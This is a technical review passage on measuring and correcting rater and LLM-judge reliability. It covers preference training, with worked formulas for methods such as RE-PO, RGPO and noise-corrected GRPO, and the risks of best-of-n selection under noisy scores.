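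The correction mattered most at a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge failed 56% of all essays when their human scores were high enough to pass. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. A developer who filters outputs with a fixed cut-off can expect both kinds of error to remain. When Sunkavalli estimated the correction separately for two versions of Claude Sonnet, it removed almost all of the 133-point drop between them.

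Correcting by a constant works less well when a judge's severity depends on quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, all eleven judges were harsher towards better essays, which corresponds to an a below 1. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. This pattern is hard to detect reliably because the best-scored essays in any set tend to include some that one person overrated, and a judge will seem harsh towards those. Sunkavalli avoided the problem by sorting the essays by one person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with a second person's.

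Severity can also depend on the subject. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do this less.

The order of the questions also affected four of the nine judges. When the questions ran from genocide to general sentiment instead of the other way round, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. Severity also varied with the group a comment was about. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each judge and each of 14 groups of people, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significantly different from zero. All nine judges labelled comments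 about Muslims as hateful more readily than their overall severity predicted. Subtracting one number per judge would leave these content-dependent differences in the scores.

Even after correction for severity, LLM judges and people may disagree about quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the scores that eight people and 17 fairly small open-weight judges gave 1,600 news summaries. The correlation between the two sets of quality estimates was only 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when only the three human experts and the seven largest judges were included, so changing the raters greatly improved agreement in a way that correcting for severity could not.

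They also looked at where scores fell far from the models' predictions, a sign that raters found a summary hard to judge. People and LLMs mostly had trouble with different cases. The rank correlation between their difficulties was 0.18 for whole summaries and 0.09 for summaries judged on a single quality, such as coherence. LLMs had the most trouble judging whether a summary agreed with its source, while people had the most trouble judging whether it read coherently. A developer who sends outputs to a person only when LLM judges disagree will therefore miss many of the outputs on which people would have disagreed.

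## Weighting raters when training on preferences

When one rater compares two answers, that rater's leniency cancels out, but the rater may still pick the worse answer, and some raters do so far more often than others. Ordinary training doesn't account for this difference in reliability. Raj points out that pooling everyone's preferences into one reward model discards the record of who gave each label. The resulting model fits an average rater who may not match any real one.

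A developer who has estimated how reliable the raters are can use the estimates in four ways:

| Choice | What the developer must know | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop raters | Who answers at random or by a fixed pattern | A few obvious spammers in a large pool |
| Weight labels | Each rater's accuracy | Raters apply the same standard but make mistakes at different rates |
| Correct labels or rewards | The rates of false positives and false negatives | An LLM judge or program with stable error rates, and trusted labels to measure them |
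| Model sharpness | Each rater's β, ideally for each topic | Raters who mostly go wrong on close calls |

Dropping raters is the simplest choice and the easiest to overdo. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested, on fairly subjective tasks, three common methods for finding spammers from their labels alone. Most spammers gave labels in much the same proportions as good raters, and the methods reliably caught only the few who followed a fixed pattern. Under most methods, removing more people narrowed the range of opinions without catching spammers more accurately.

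### What developers are known to do

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority vote, which gives every rater the same weight, as the standard way to combine several people's labels. In its original release of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA left out the samples on which raters disagreed most.

Much less is public about the leading laboratories' models, and Chalkidis found that their documentation gives few details about annotators. OpenAI's 2020 summary ratings identify each rater, but readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether OpenAI weighted anyone's scores in training. The published training tests of the methods below used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the benefit for much larger models is unknown.

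### Sharpness in a reward model

A developer can build sharpness into the reward model by multiplying the Bradley–Terry gap by each rater's β. Each label then pushes the gap between the two rewards toward the rater's choice with a force of

β · (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the reward model currently gives to that choice. If the reward model rates two answers as equal, a label from a rater with β = 3 has a force of 1.5, six times that of a label from a rater with β = 0.5.

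This formula works well if raters miss small differences but notice large ones, but it handles slips such as misclicks badly. If a label contradicts a two-point gap in the reward model's scores, its force on the model is 3.0 when it comes from the sharp rater and 0.37 when it comes from the other one. A sharp rater should almost never get such a pair wrong, so a misclick by that rater counts as strong evidence that the reward model is mistaken.

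The developer also has to estimate β, and one value per rater may not be enough. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) lets β vary with the question, so the algorithm has to learn which questions each rater answers reliably. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead predicts β from information about the rater. This method needs fewer ratings per person, but it gives two people with the same background the same estimate even if only one of them pays attention.

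### How RE-PO weights labels

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the idea behind Crowd-BT to training the policy itself. Each annotator has an accuracy η, the chance that their label matches the preference they would have recorded without error. The policy supplies the second opinion. Under DPO, its own probabilities imply a chance p that the answer labelled better really is better. Training repeats four steps:

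1. Calculate p for each label in the batch from the current policy.
2. Combine p with the annotator's accuracy to get the probability that the label is correct:

   w = p·η / (p·η + (1 − p)(1 − η))

3. Update the policy to reduce a loss that counts the label with weight w and the opposite label with weight 1 − w:

   loss = −[w · ln p + (1 − w) · ln(1 − p)]

4. Move η toward the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch. In the main experiments, η started at 0.9 and moved a tenth of the way each time.

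Suppose the policy gives a label a 20% chance of being right. If the annotator's accuracy is 0.9, the label's weight is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. If the annotator's accuracy is 0.6, the weight is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27.

The loss moves the policy's probability from p toward w, with a force of w − p. When p is 0.20 and w is 0.27, training therefore raises the policy's probability, even though a weight of 0.27 means that the label is probably wrong.

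| Annotator's accuracy | Weight of the label | Force toward the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (no estimate) | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Cao and colleagues write that a low weight flips the direction of training, but their formula does this only when the annotator's estimated accuracy is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the method can ignore a label but not reverse it.

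RE-PO also handles slips differently from a sharpness model. If p is 1%, a label from an annotator with 0.9 accuracy has a force of only 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO. In one real example, the prompt asked for only a category number. The answer labelled better gave the right number but then invented and solved further problems, while the rejected answer gave the same number with a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

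### What RE-PO gained

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. They added it to DPO and three related methods, each with a Mistral and a Llama model. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in two of the eight.

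The largest gain was 7 points, from 28.5% to 35.5%, but changing either the starting value of η or the speed of its updates reduced the gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

The datasets for these eight tests didn't record who gave each label, so the researchers treated all the labels as one annotator's work. The gains therefore came from discounting labels that were unlikely under the policy, not from trusting some annotators more than others.

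The test that used individual accuracies was on MultiPref, a set of comparisons labeled by 227 identified people. Compared with ordinary DPO, RE-PO raised the adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with the Mistral model and from 36.7% to 41.1% with the Llama model. The test didn't include a version of RE-PO that gives everyone the same η, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using a separate accuracy for each annotator.

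### RGPO

RE-PO needs only one label per pair because it compares that label with the policy's own ranking of the two outputs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RGPO, a two-stage method that needs several labels per pair because it compares annotators with each other.

The first stage runs the Dawid–Skene algorithm with three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. This gives a confusion matrix for each annotator and a most probable label for each pair. RGPO removes the pairs whose most probable label is a tie. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their matrix, which are the estimated probabilities of choosing the correct label, so random guessing scores about 0.33.

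The second stage weights the remaining pairs by how strongly their annotators agreed. It leaves out votes for a tie, counts each other vote in proportion to the annotator's reliability and calculates the share of the total on each side. The entropy of that split, H, runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even one. The pair's weight in the DPO loss is

weight = ½ · (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

where λ sets how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and four equally reliable annotators, a 4–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–1 vote gets 0.59. The formula can't give less than 0.5, so even a bitterly contested pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one if it survives the first stage.

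That floor seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues used 1 − H itself as the weight, which gives contested pairs almost no weight, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was no better than plain DPO's. They attribute this to smaller updates overall.

Adding RGPO to DPO and two related methods, using two models and two datasets, improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and made the other four slightly worse. The largest improvements came with SimPO, one of the related methods. On HelpSteer2, training with SimPO alone cut a Llama model's raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO added, the win rate was 25.6%, still lower than before training.

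Removing one stage at a time shows which stages produced the gain. These results are for a Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user questions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO, second stage only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO, first stage only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
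| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of RGPO's gain came from the inferred labels. But the first stage also changed which pairs the policy was trained on, because it classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while a simple vote classed 12% that way. Filtering by the annotators' own stated confidence gave part of the same benefit, so some of the gain may come from removing doubtful pairs rather than from identifying better annotators.

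Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. Shrinkage would have pulled those scores toward the average. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone listed in the same position as one annotator. The gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore weak evidence that weighting real people helps.

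### Correcting rewards in GRPO

If a developer knows how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, the rewards can be corrected so that they are right on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses the formula

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

where J is the signal factor from the section on training methods. With error rates of 20% each way, J is 0.6, so a pass becomes 1.33 and a fail becomes −0.33. A right answer passes 80% of the time and earns 1 on average, while a wrong answer earns 0.

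Applying the same correction to every reward can't change how the answers in a group rank. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which works much like raising the learning rate. In GRPO, it cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so the method also replaces that standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors.

On grade-school maths problems with two real reward models, the correction raised Dr. GRPO's accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming tasks the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. With GRPO, the full method gained 2.7 and 2.8 points, but gains of that size could be due to chance. In the same experiment, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should have changed nothing, yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other, most likely because results vary randomly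 between training runs.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the training questions, about 1,500, to estimate the error rates, and altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong. A judge may spot these planted mistakes more easily than those the policy makes.

Separate error rates for each rater would make the correction more useful by letting it remove a lenient judge's bonus within a group. This is untested, because the experiments used one pair of rates for everything. The paper's formula also requires about 600 right and 600 wrong answers to guarantee J to within 20% for a single judge with J = 0.6, which is practical for an LLM judge but rarely for a person.

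Rewards corrected in this way are unsuitable for filtering or best-of-n selection. Suppose a careful judge makes 5% errors each way and an erratic one makes 30%. A pass from the careful judge becomes 0.95/0.9 = 1.06, and a pass from the erratic judge becomes 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Policy-gradient training averages these large values with negative ones, but a filter would rank the erratic judge's passes above the careful judge's. If half of all answers are right, an answer the careful judge passes is right 95% of the time, compared with 70% for the erratic judge. A developer who selects outputs should instead rank them by their probability of being right.

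### Calibrating a whole panel of judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that keeping only the best few judges from an LLM panel is often a mistake when the developer wants a probability rather than just a winner. Calibration means using some trusted labels to adjust the panel's probabilities until, for example, answers given a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time.

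If a developer knows that a judge is right 30% of the time, reversing the judge's votes makes them as useful as votes from a judge who is right 70% of the time. Only a judge who is right exactly 50% of the time adds nothing. In theory, extra votes can never make the best possible prediction worse, but a developer with few trusted labels may not find that prediction.

On four benchmarks, Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with panels of the three, five and ten most accurate judges. Before calibration, the smaller panels usually did better. On JudgeBench, the top three judges were right 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38 together. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception involved a panel with two judges who did worse than chance.

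The size of the advantage is hard to trust. A majority vote on JudgeBench was right only 70% of the time, but after calibration with a three-parameter curve, its log loss was 0.023, equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of about 98%. A curve that only rescales the vote could hardly achieve this unless the correct answer nearly always had the same label in the data. The curve could then predict that label regardless of how the judges voted. Developers who repeat the test can rule this out by putting the better answer first in half of the pairs.

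Li did not train a policy on the results. A calibrated probability could replace w in RE-PO's loss, where its accuracy would matter. If the developer only needs to know which answer won, the uncalibrated results support using a few good judges.

### When the policy grades its annotators

RE-PO estimates an annotator's accuracy from how well their labels match the policy's probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true accuracy if those probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

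A policy that is wrong about only one subject could cause the same failure there. Suppose an expert labels pairs on a subject the policy misunderstands. The expert is always right, but the policy favours the other answer in 60% of the pairs, and it is 80% confident each time. By the policy's reckoning, an annotator with accuracy η should agree with its favourite with probability

0.8η + 0.2(1 − η)

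The expert agrees 40% of the time, which gives η = 0.33. This is below 0.5, so training now moves the policy away from every label the expert gives.

The calculation holds the policy's probabilities fixed. In practice η starts at 0.9, so the policy may learn from the expert before the estimate falls. This is less likely if the expert gives only a few labels and hundreds of other annotators share the policy's misconception.

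Cao and colleagues did not see this failure. When they added random errors to copies of UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o's labels to measure the true accuracies, RE-PO's estimates were close to those accuracies. But random errors don't reproduce the problem, which arises only when the policy and many annotators are wrong in the same way. Their benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, may not reveal it either, because its LLM judge could have the same misconception. The gains on MultiPref held up with a second LLM judge, which rules out a quirk of one judge but not an error that many judges make.

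As precautions, the developer can keep η above 0.5 unless gold items show that a rater has reversed the scale, and can set experts' accuracies from gold items alone. MultiPref includes both domain experts and ordinary annotators, so a simple test of the method would be to check that the experts get higher estimates.

### When agreement penalizes experts and minorities

RGPO judges annotators by their agreement with each other rather than by using the policy, but it has a similar weakness. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case where a few experts work among many spammers. The spammers outvote the experts under majority vote, whereas Dawid–Skene identifies the experts. The paper also describes a case where some raters are expert in only one type of item. Dawid–Skene gives these raters most of the weight on every type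 and so mislabels the items they don't understand, while majority vote works well.

Raters with different values lose influence even where they agree with everyone else. Suppose 80% of raters share one taste and 20% another. The two groups want the same answer in 70% of pairs and opposite answers in the rest, and everyone follows their own taste 95% of the time. Measured against the majority's taste, the minority's accuracy is

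0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%

In a vote weighted by log-odds of accuracy, a minority rater's vote then has a weight of 0.75 and a majority rater's has 2.94. A minority vote counts about a quarter as much, even on the 70% of pairs where both groups are equally accurate. If the developer estimates accuracy only on pairs where the groups disagree, the minority's estimated accuracy is 5%, and each minority vote for one answer is treated as strong evidence for the other.

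Sharpness models can produce the same error. Freedman and colleagues' model, for example, assumes that raters share the same values, so it rates a person who wants something else as less sharp.

*NUTMEG* (2025) avoids this by estimating a separate correct label for each group of raters. In simulations where the minority had a quarter as much data as the majority, it recovered most of the true labels for both groups. Its estimates of rater competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values and were about equally good for both groups. The labels it estimated for the minority were still less accurate, and their accuracy fell by about 4% as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%, because some items had too few minority raters to distinguish real disagreement from a careless answer.

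### Whether disagreement is error

RE-PO and RGPO both assume that each pair has one underlying preference and that a conflicting label is probably a mistake. Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion after examining disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets that provided much of the evidence for these methods.

They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

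| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the answer was | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers, which annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of disagreements involved taste or an unclear prompt. For example, when a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53, and a rater could reasonably prefer either. The classification is somewhat uncertain because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6).

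An annotator who consistently prefers short answers may therefore get a low reliability score from either method. Training would then discount a common preference as if it were carelessness, and the policy would favor the majority's preferred length more strongly than the votes justify.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes gives a reward gap of 0.41, a mild preference for A. Replacing the votes with the majority's choice trains the reward model as if everyone preferred A. Keeping all the votes does not always prevent this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models still gave about as large a reward gap to pairs that divided raters as to pairs they agreed on. Reward models they trained to predict a distribution of scores for each answer were much better at identifying which pairs would divide people.

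There is also a good case for a single standard, because a policy with no information about the user has to give one answer, and some rules need to apply to everyone. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may want the model to refuse whenever any users think it should, or to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Neither rule follows from a majority vote, and the LLM judges they tested tended to give models lower scores for following such rules.

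*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* says that averaging recovers a real signal when raters understand the criterion in the same way, they hold stable views, and the task doesn't distort their answers. Comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet all three conditions. Huang and colleagues defend RGPO on more modest grounds, describing the preference it infers as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer.

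Liu and colleagues argue that the developer must first decide what to estimate, which could be the average preference, a group's, an individual's or a compromise that is robust to differences between them. Weighting raters by reliability makes sense for factual accuracy or compliance with a written policy, where a rater can be wrong, but much less sense for length, tone and humour.

### Telling error from difference

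Repeated items give the most direct evidence. A person with a different taste should give the same answer next week, when the wording changes slightly or when the two answers swap places. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Share | Example | Suggested treatment |
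|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 57% | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Drop or reduce the weight |
| A preference formed on the spot | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
| A failure in the task | 9% | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
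| A real but unsettled view | 2% | Agreement with a political judgement, scored 63 and 85 | Keep |

The sorting depends heavily on what each conversation was about, so the shares are approximate. Rewording can have even larger effects. One person in PluriHarms rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm in one phrasing and 0 in another.

Repeating questions can't detect a rater who consistently applies a different criterion. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will still give consistent answers. Whether this counts as error depends on the instructions. The developer can ask a few raters how they understood the word, then rewrite the question and see whether the disagreement disappears.

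Where a correct answer exists, gold items can help distinguish careless raters from those with different tastes. A rater who does well on factual gold items but often disagrees with others about style probably has different tastes, while one who also does badly on the gold items is probably careless. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation when raters who share a language or profession disagree with the rest in the same direction on the same kinds of prompt, and do so again on new prompts. They may still share a misunderstanding, so the pattern alone can't show who is right.

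Another approach is to ask raters for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label they gave to pairs of sentences, then judge whether each label and explanation pair was valid. This separates labels that have a defensible reason from those judged invalid on review. Of the automatic methods they tested for finding the errors, GPT-4 did best but still did worse than people. Writing explanations for every comparison would take too long, but a developer could ask for them on a sample of the labels that a weighting method is about to discount.

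## Selecting outputs and checking who scored the winners

Reliability weights suit methods that train on every label. Best-of-n and filtering keep only a few outputs, so the developer needs a rule for choosing between outputs whose scores are not equally trustworthy.

### Three rules for one choice

Suppose three answers to a prompt have one score each, and the developer has estimated each rater's σ. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example.

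| Answer | Score | Rater's σ | Expected quality, s / (1 + σ²) | Score − 0.5σ | Score − σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 2 | 0.64 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.92 | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| C | 2.6 | 1 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 1.60 |

Output A has the highest score, but output B has the highest expected quality and a 90% chance of being better than A. If we subtract a penalty of c·σ from each score, A wins narrowly when c is 0.5 and B wins clearly when c is 1. The winner changes at a c of about 0.53, and we can't determine which c to use from the three scores.

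The expected-quality rule works with a rough estimate of σ. A would have the highest expected quality only if its rater's σ were below 0.82 instead of 2. The rule is more sensitive to the average it shrinks scores toward. If the prompt is easy and its answers average 2.5, the expected qualities become 2.64 for A, 2.42 for B and 2.55 for C, so A wins. The careful rater's score is then good evidence that B is slightly below average. The developer should therefore estimate the average separately for each prompt, or at least for each type of prompt.

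When raters also differ in leniency and scale use, or when several of them score one output, the rule becomes

expected q = [Σ a(s − b)/σ²] / [1 + Σ a²/σ²]

The sums run over the raters who scored that output. Both s and q are measured relative to the average output, and the formula assumes normal, independent errors.

A fixed penalty works in the wrong direction for low scores. If a careful rater (σ = 0.5) and an erratic one (σ = 2) each score a different answer −1, the answers' expected qualities are −0.8 and −0.2. Subtracting σ turns the scores into −1.5 and −3, so the answer scored by the erratic rater looks much worse when it is probably better. This matters for DPO, where the developer also has to choose a rejected answer, because the better one to reject is the one with the lowest expected quality.

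The same rules can fill a training set. In the earlier example, careful raters scored 9,000 outputs and erratic raters scored 1,000. Here is what a developer gets by keeping the best 246 under each rule:

| Rule | Selected from erratic raters | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 132 | 1.46 |
| Highest score minus σ | 47 | 1.90 |
| Highest z-score for each rater | 25 | 1.99 |
| Highest expected quality | 0 | 2.06 |

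If careful raters had scored everything, the average would have been 2.10, so the expected-quality rule recovers nearly all of the loss. Z-scoring does almost as well without estimating σ, although the raters in this example differ only in noise.

The expected-quality rule discounts erratic raters' scores so heavily that good outputs scored by those raters have almost no chance of being selected. If erratic raters scored all the poetry, the training set would contain almost no poetry. The developer can avoid this by selecting within each topic or by getting a second rating for outputs that erratic raters scored.

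### Worst cases for simple rules

To calculate expected quality, the developer needs to know how true quality is distributed. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) examines what simpler rules can achieve without this knowledge. In its model, each option has a hidden, non-negative value drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The chooser sees an estimate of each value with normally distributed noise of known standard deviation σ.

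Choosing the option with the highest estimate can provably be arbitrarily bad. Suppose there are 1,000 options, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being worth 1,000 and otherwise worth nothing. The chooser has exact values for 958 of them and extremely noisy estimates for the other 42. One of the noisy options almost certainly has the highest estimate, and its expected value is at most about 4. The best of the exactly measured options is worth more than 600 on average.

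Subtracting a penalty of c·σ from each estimate can also be arbitrarily bad. The proof uses one exactly measured option, a small group with slight noise and a huge number with large noise. If c is small, a very noisy option wins. If c is large, the penalty also excludes the slightly noisy group, where the chooser could have found a good option. No value of c works, even one chosen after seeing the estimates. But the slightly noisy group has only n^(1/5626) members out of n options, so n would need nearly 1,700 digits for the group to have two members. The proof shows that penalties have no general guarantee, not that they fail with 16 answers.

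Azizzadenesheli and colleagues propose ignoring the noisiest options. Their rule draws a random fraction, keeps that fraction of the options, starting from the least noisy, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The fraction is random because, without knowing how values are distributed, the chooser can't tell how much noise is too much. The rule needs only a ranking of the options by noise, which is easier to get than each option's σ.

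If a share c of the n options has noise σ below a certain limit, the rule is guaranteed to earn, on average, at least c²/20 of the best option's value. The limit is the expected value of the best of these low-noise options, divided by 5√(2 ln n), which is about 15 when n is 100.

If half of the options qualify, the guarantee is one eightieth of the best option's value. On a scale from 0 to 10, a randomly chosen output is probably worth about half as much as the best one, so this guarantee has no practical value for ordinary ratings. The guarantee matters when a few options are worth far more than the rest. Ignoring very noisy scores is still useful. In the example with 10,000 outputs, leaving out every output the erratic raters scored and taking the best 246 of the rest also gives an average quality of 2.06.

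### When bad outputs get the noisiest scores

These rules assume that a rater is equally noisy on every output. But a rater might score good outputs consistently and bad ones erratically, because it detects fatal mistakes only some of the time.

Suppose half of the answers are good (q = +1) and half are bad (q = −1). One judge scores them all, and its errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 on good answers and 2 on bad ones. An answer that scores 2 is good 63% of the time, but one that scores 3 is good only 1% of the time. A good answer would need an error of four standard deviations to reach 3, while a bad one needs an error of only two.

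| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the highest-scored answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 16 | 48% |
| 64 | 13% |

Best-of-n helps when n is small, but by n = 16 it is slightly worse than choosing at random. Having one judge score all the answers to a prompt doesn't prevent this, because the noise depends on the answer, not on who scores it.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if scoring errors are normally distributed and their size depends on true quality, the quality of the highest-scoring of n outputs approaches the level where the noise is largest as n grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. The paper also simulates six settings with more noise on bad outputs. In four of them, the quality of the selected output clearly fell as n rose to 512. In one of those four, the scores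 still put 83% of pairs in the right order, so good accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't rule out the problem.

The shape of the error distribution affects how well selection works, even when the size of the errors doesn't depend on quality. With normal errors, the selected output keeps getting better as n, the number of outputs compared, grows. With somewhat longer tails, as in a Laplace distribution, its quality levels off. With very long tails, its quality eventually falls back to the average, because nearly every extreme score then comes from a huge error.

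With an unusual error distribution, a higher score can be evidence of a worse output. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give an example in which an output's quality is either −1 or +1 and the error added to it is either −10 or +10. An output that scores 9 is then worse than one that scores −9, because the only sums that give those scores are −1 + 10 and 1 − 10.

### Testing the top of the score range

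Best-of-n depends on how accurate the scores are at the top of the range. With n = 64, the winner's score is in the top 1% of all scores about half the time. A judge's average accuracy over all outputs is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the outputs that win.

Gui and colleagues propose a test that uses outputs whose true quality is known, such as programs with unit tests:

1. Draw many answers to each prompt and score them.
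2. Take the highest-scored answers, for example the top four of 32.
3. Subtract the average true quality of all the answers from the average true quality of these four.
4. If the result is negative, use half of the data to choose a lower n, and check on the other half that it helps.

Stretching or shifting the scores doesn't change the result, because the test uses only their order.

They ran it on a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt, using 13 reward models on five kinds of task. The result was negative in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them in Python programming. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, best-of-n was worse than a single random answer, and accuracy had fallen by 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32.

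Limiting n when the test failed raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, but by only 0.85 points across all 65. A softer version of best-of-n, which doesn't always take the top answer, did about as well. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the new test at predicting where a limit would help. A developer who already measures ranking accuracy on each type of task may therefore learn little from the test beyond how large n can safely be. But a test with 32 answers per prompt can't show what would happen at n = 500.

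### Pessimistic selection

In reinforcement learning, pessimism means subtracting from each estimated value a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it with two options whose true values are 1 and 0. The chooser has measured the better option many times and the worse one only once, with a standard deviation of 1 per measurement. The worse option looks better about 16% of the time, and more measurements of the better option can't make this much less likely. With 100 measurements of the better option, subtracting two standard errors from each average lowers the chance of picking the worse one to about 0.3%.

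The benefit is largest when data are scarce. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) tested a milder penalty in simulations of a system that learns from recorded decisions. The system chose the action with the highest estimated value, either with no penalty or after subtracting 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate. With the least data, the penalty cut how often the system chose a poorly measured action from 49% to 23%. With the most data, it cut that rate from 2% to 0.1%, and the decisions improved very little.

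For a reward model, the developer must first estimate how uncertain each score is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the reward. They tested this with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, drawing up to 512 answers per question:

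| Accuracy at n = 512 | Reward model only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Without the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K had peaked at 79.3% with a smaller n and then declined, so the penalty both prevented the decline and raised accuracy above that peak. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model was of little use there.

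This penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, so an unusually good answer could lose points too. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was high partly because the answer didn't follow the required format.

A developer who knows each rater's σ and the spread of true quality doesn't need a pessimistic penalty, because the expected-quality rule uses the same information better. A penalty is more useful when the spread is unknown. The developer can then choose c using a few hundred outputs with trusted ratings.

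### Re-scoring winners with fresh raters

A developer can also correct the selection without knowing anything about the first raters, by having new raters score the winners. The new scores played no part in the selection, so the optimizer's curse doesn't affect them, and they are right on average if the new raters aren't lenient.

In the worked example, the 246 outputs that scored above 2.5 have an average score of 3.3 and an average true quality of 1.46. If careful raters score them again, the new scores average about 1.46. Keeping the half with the highest new scores raises the average true quality to about 2.3, whereas raising the original cut-off until half remained would lower it to 1.3. Re-scoring adds only 2.5% to the number of ratings.

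Four precautions make re-scoring more reliable:

- The new raters shouldn't see the first score, which could influence theirs.
- They should be among the most careful available. If the developer draws them from the original pool, a tenth of the new scores will again be erratic.
- A second call to the same LLM judge doesn't count as a fresh rating, because the judge will probably repeat any error that depends on the content.
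- Once the developer has selected on the new scores, the curse affects them too. A fair estimate of the final set's quality needs a third rating, at least for a sample.

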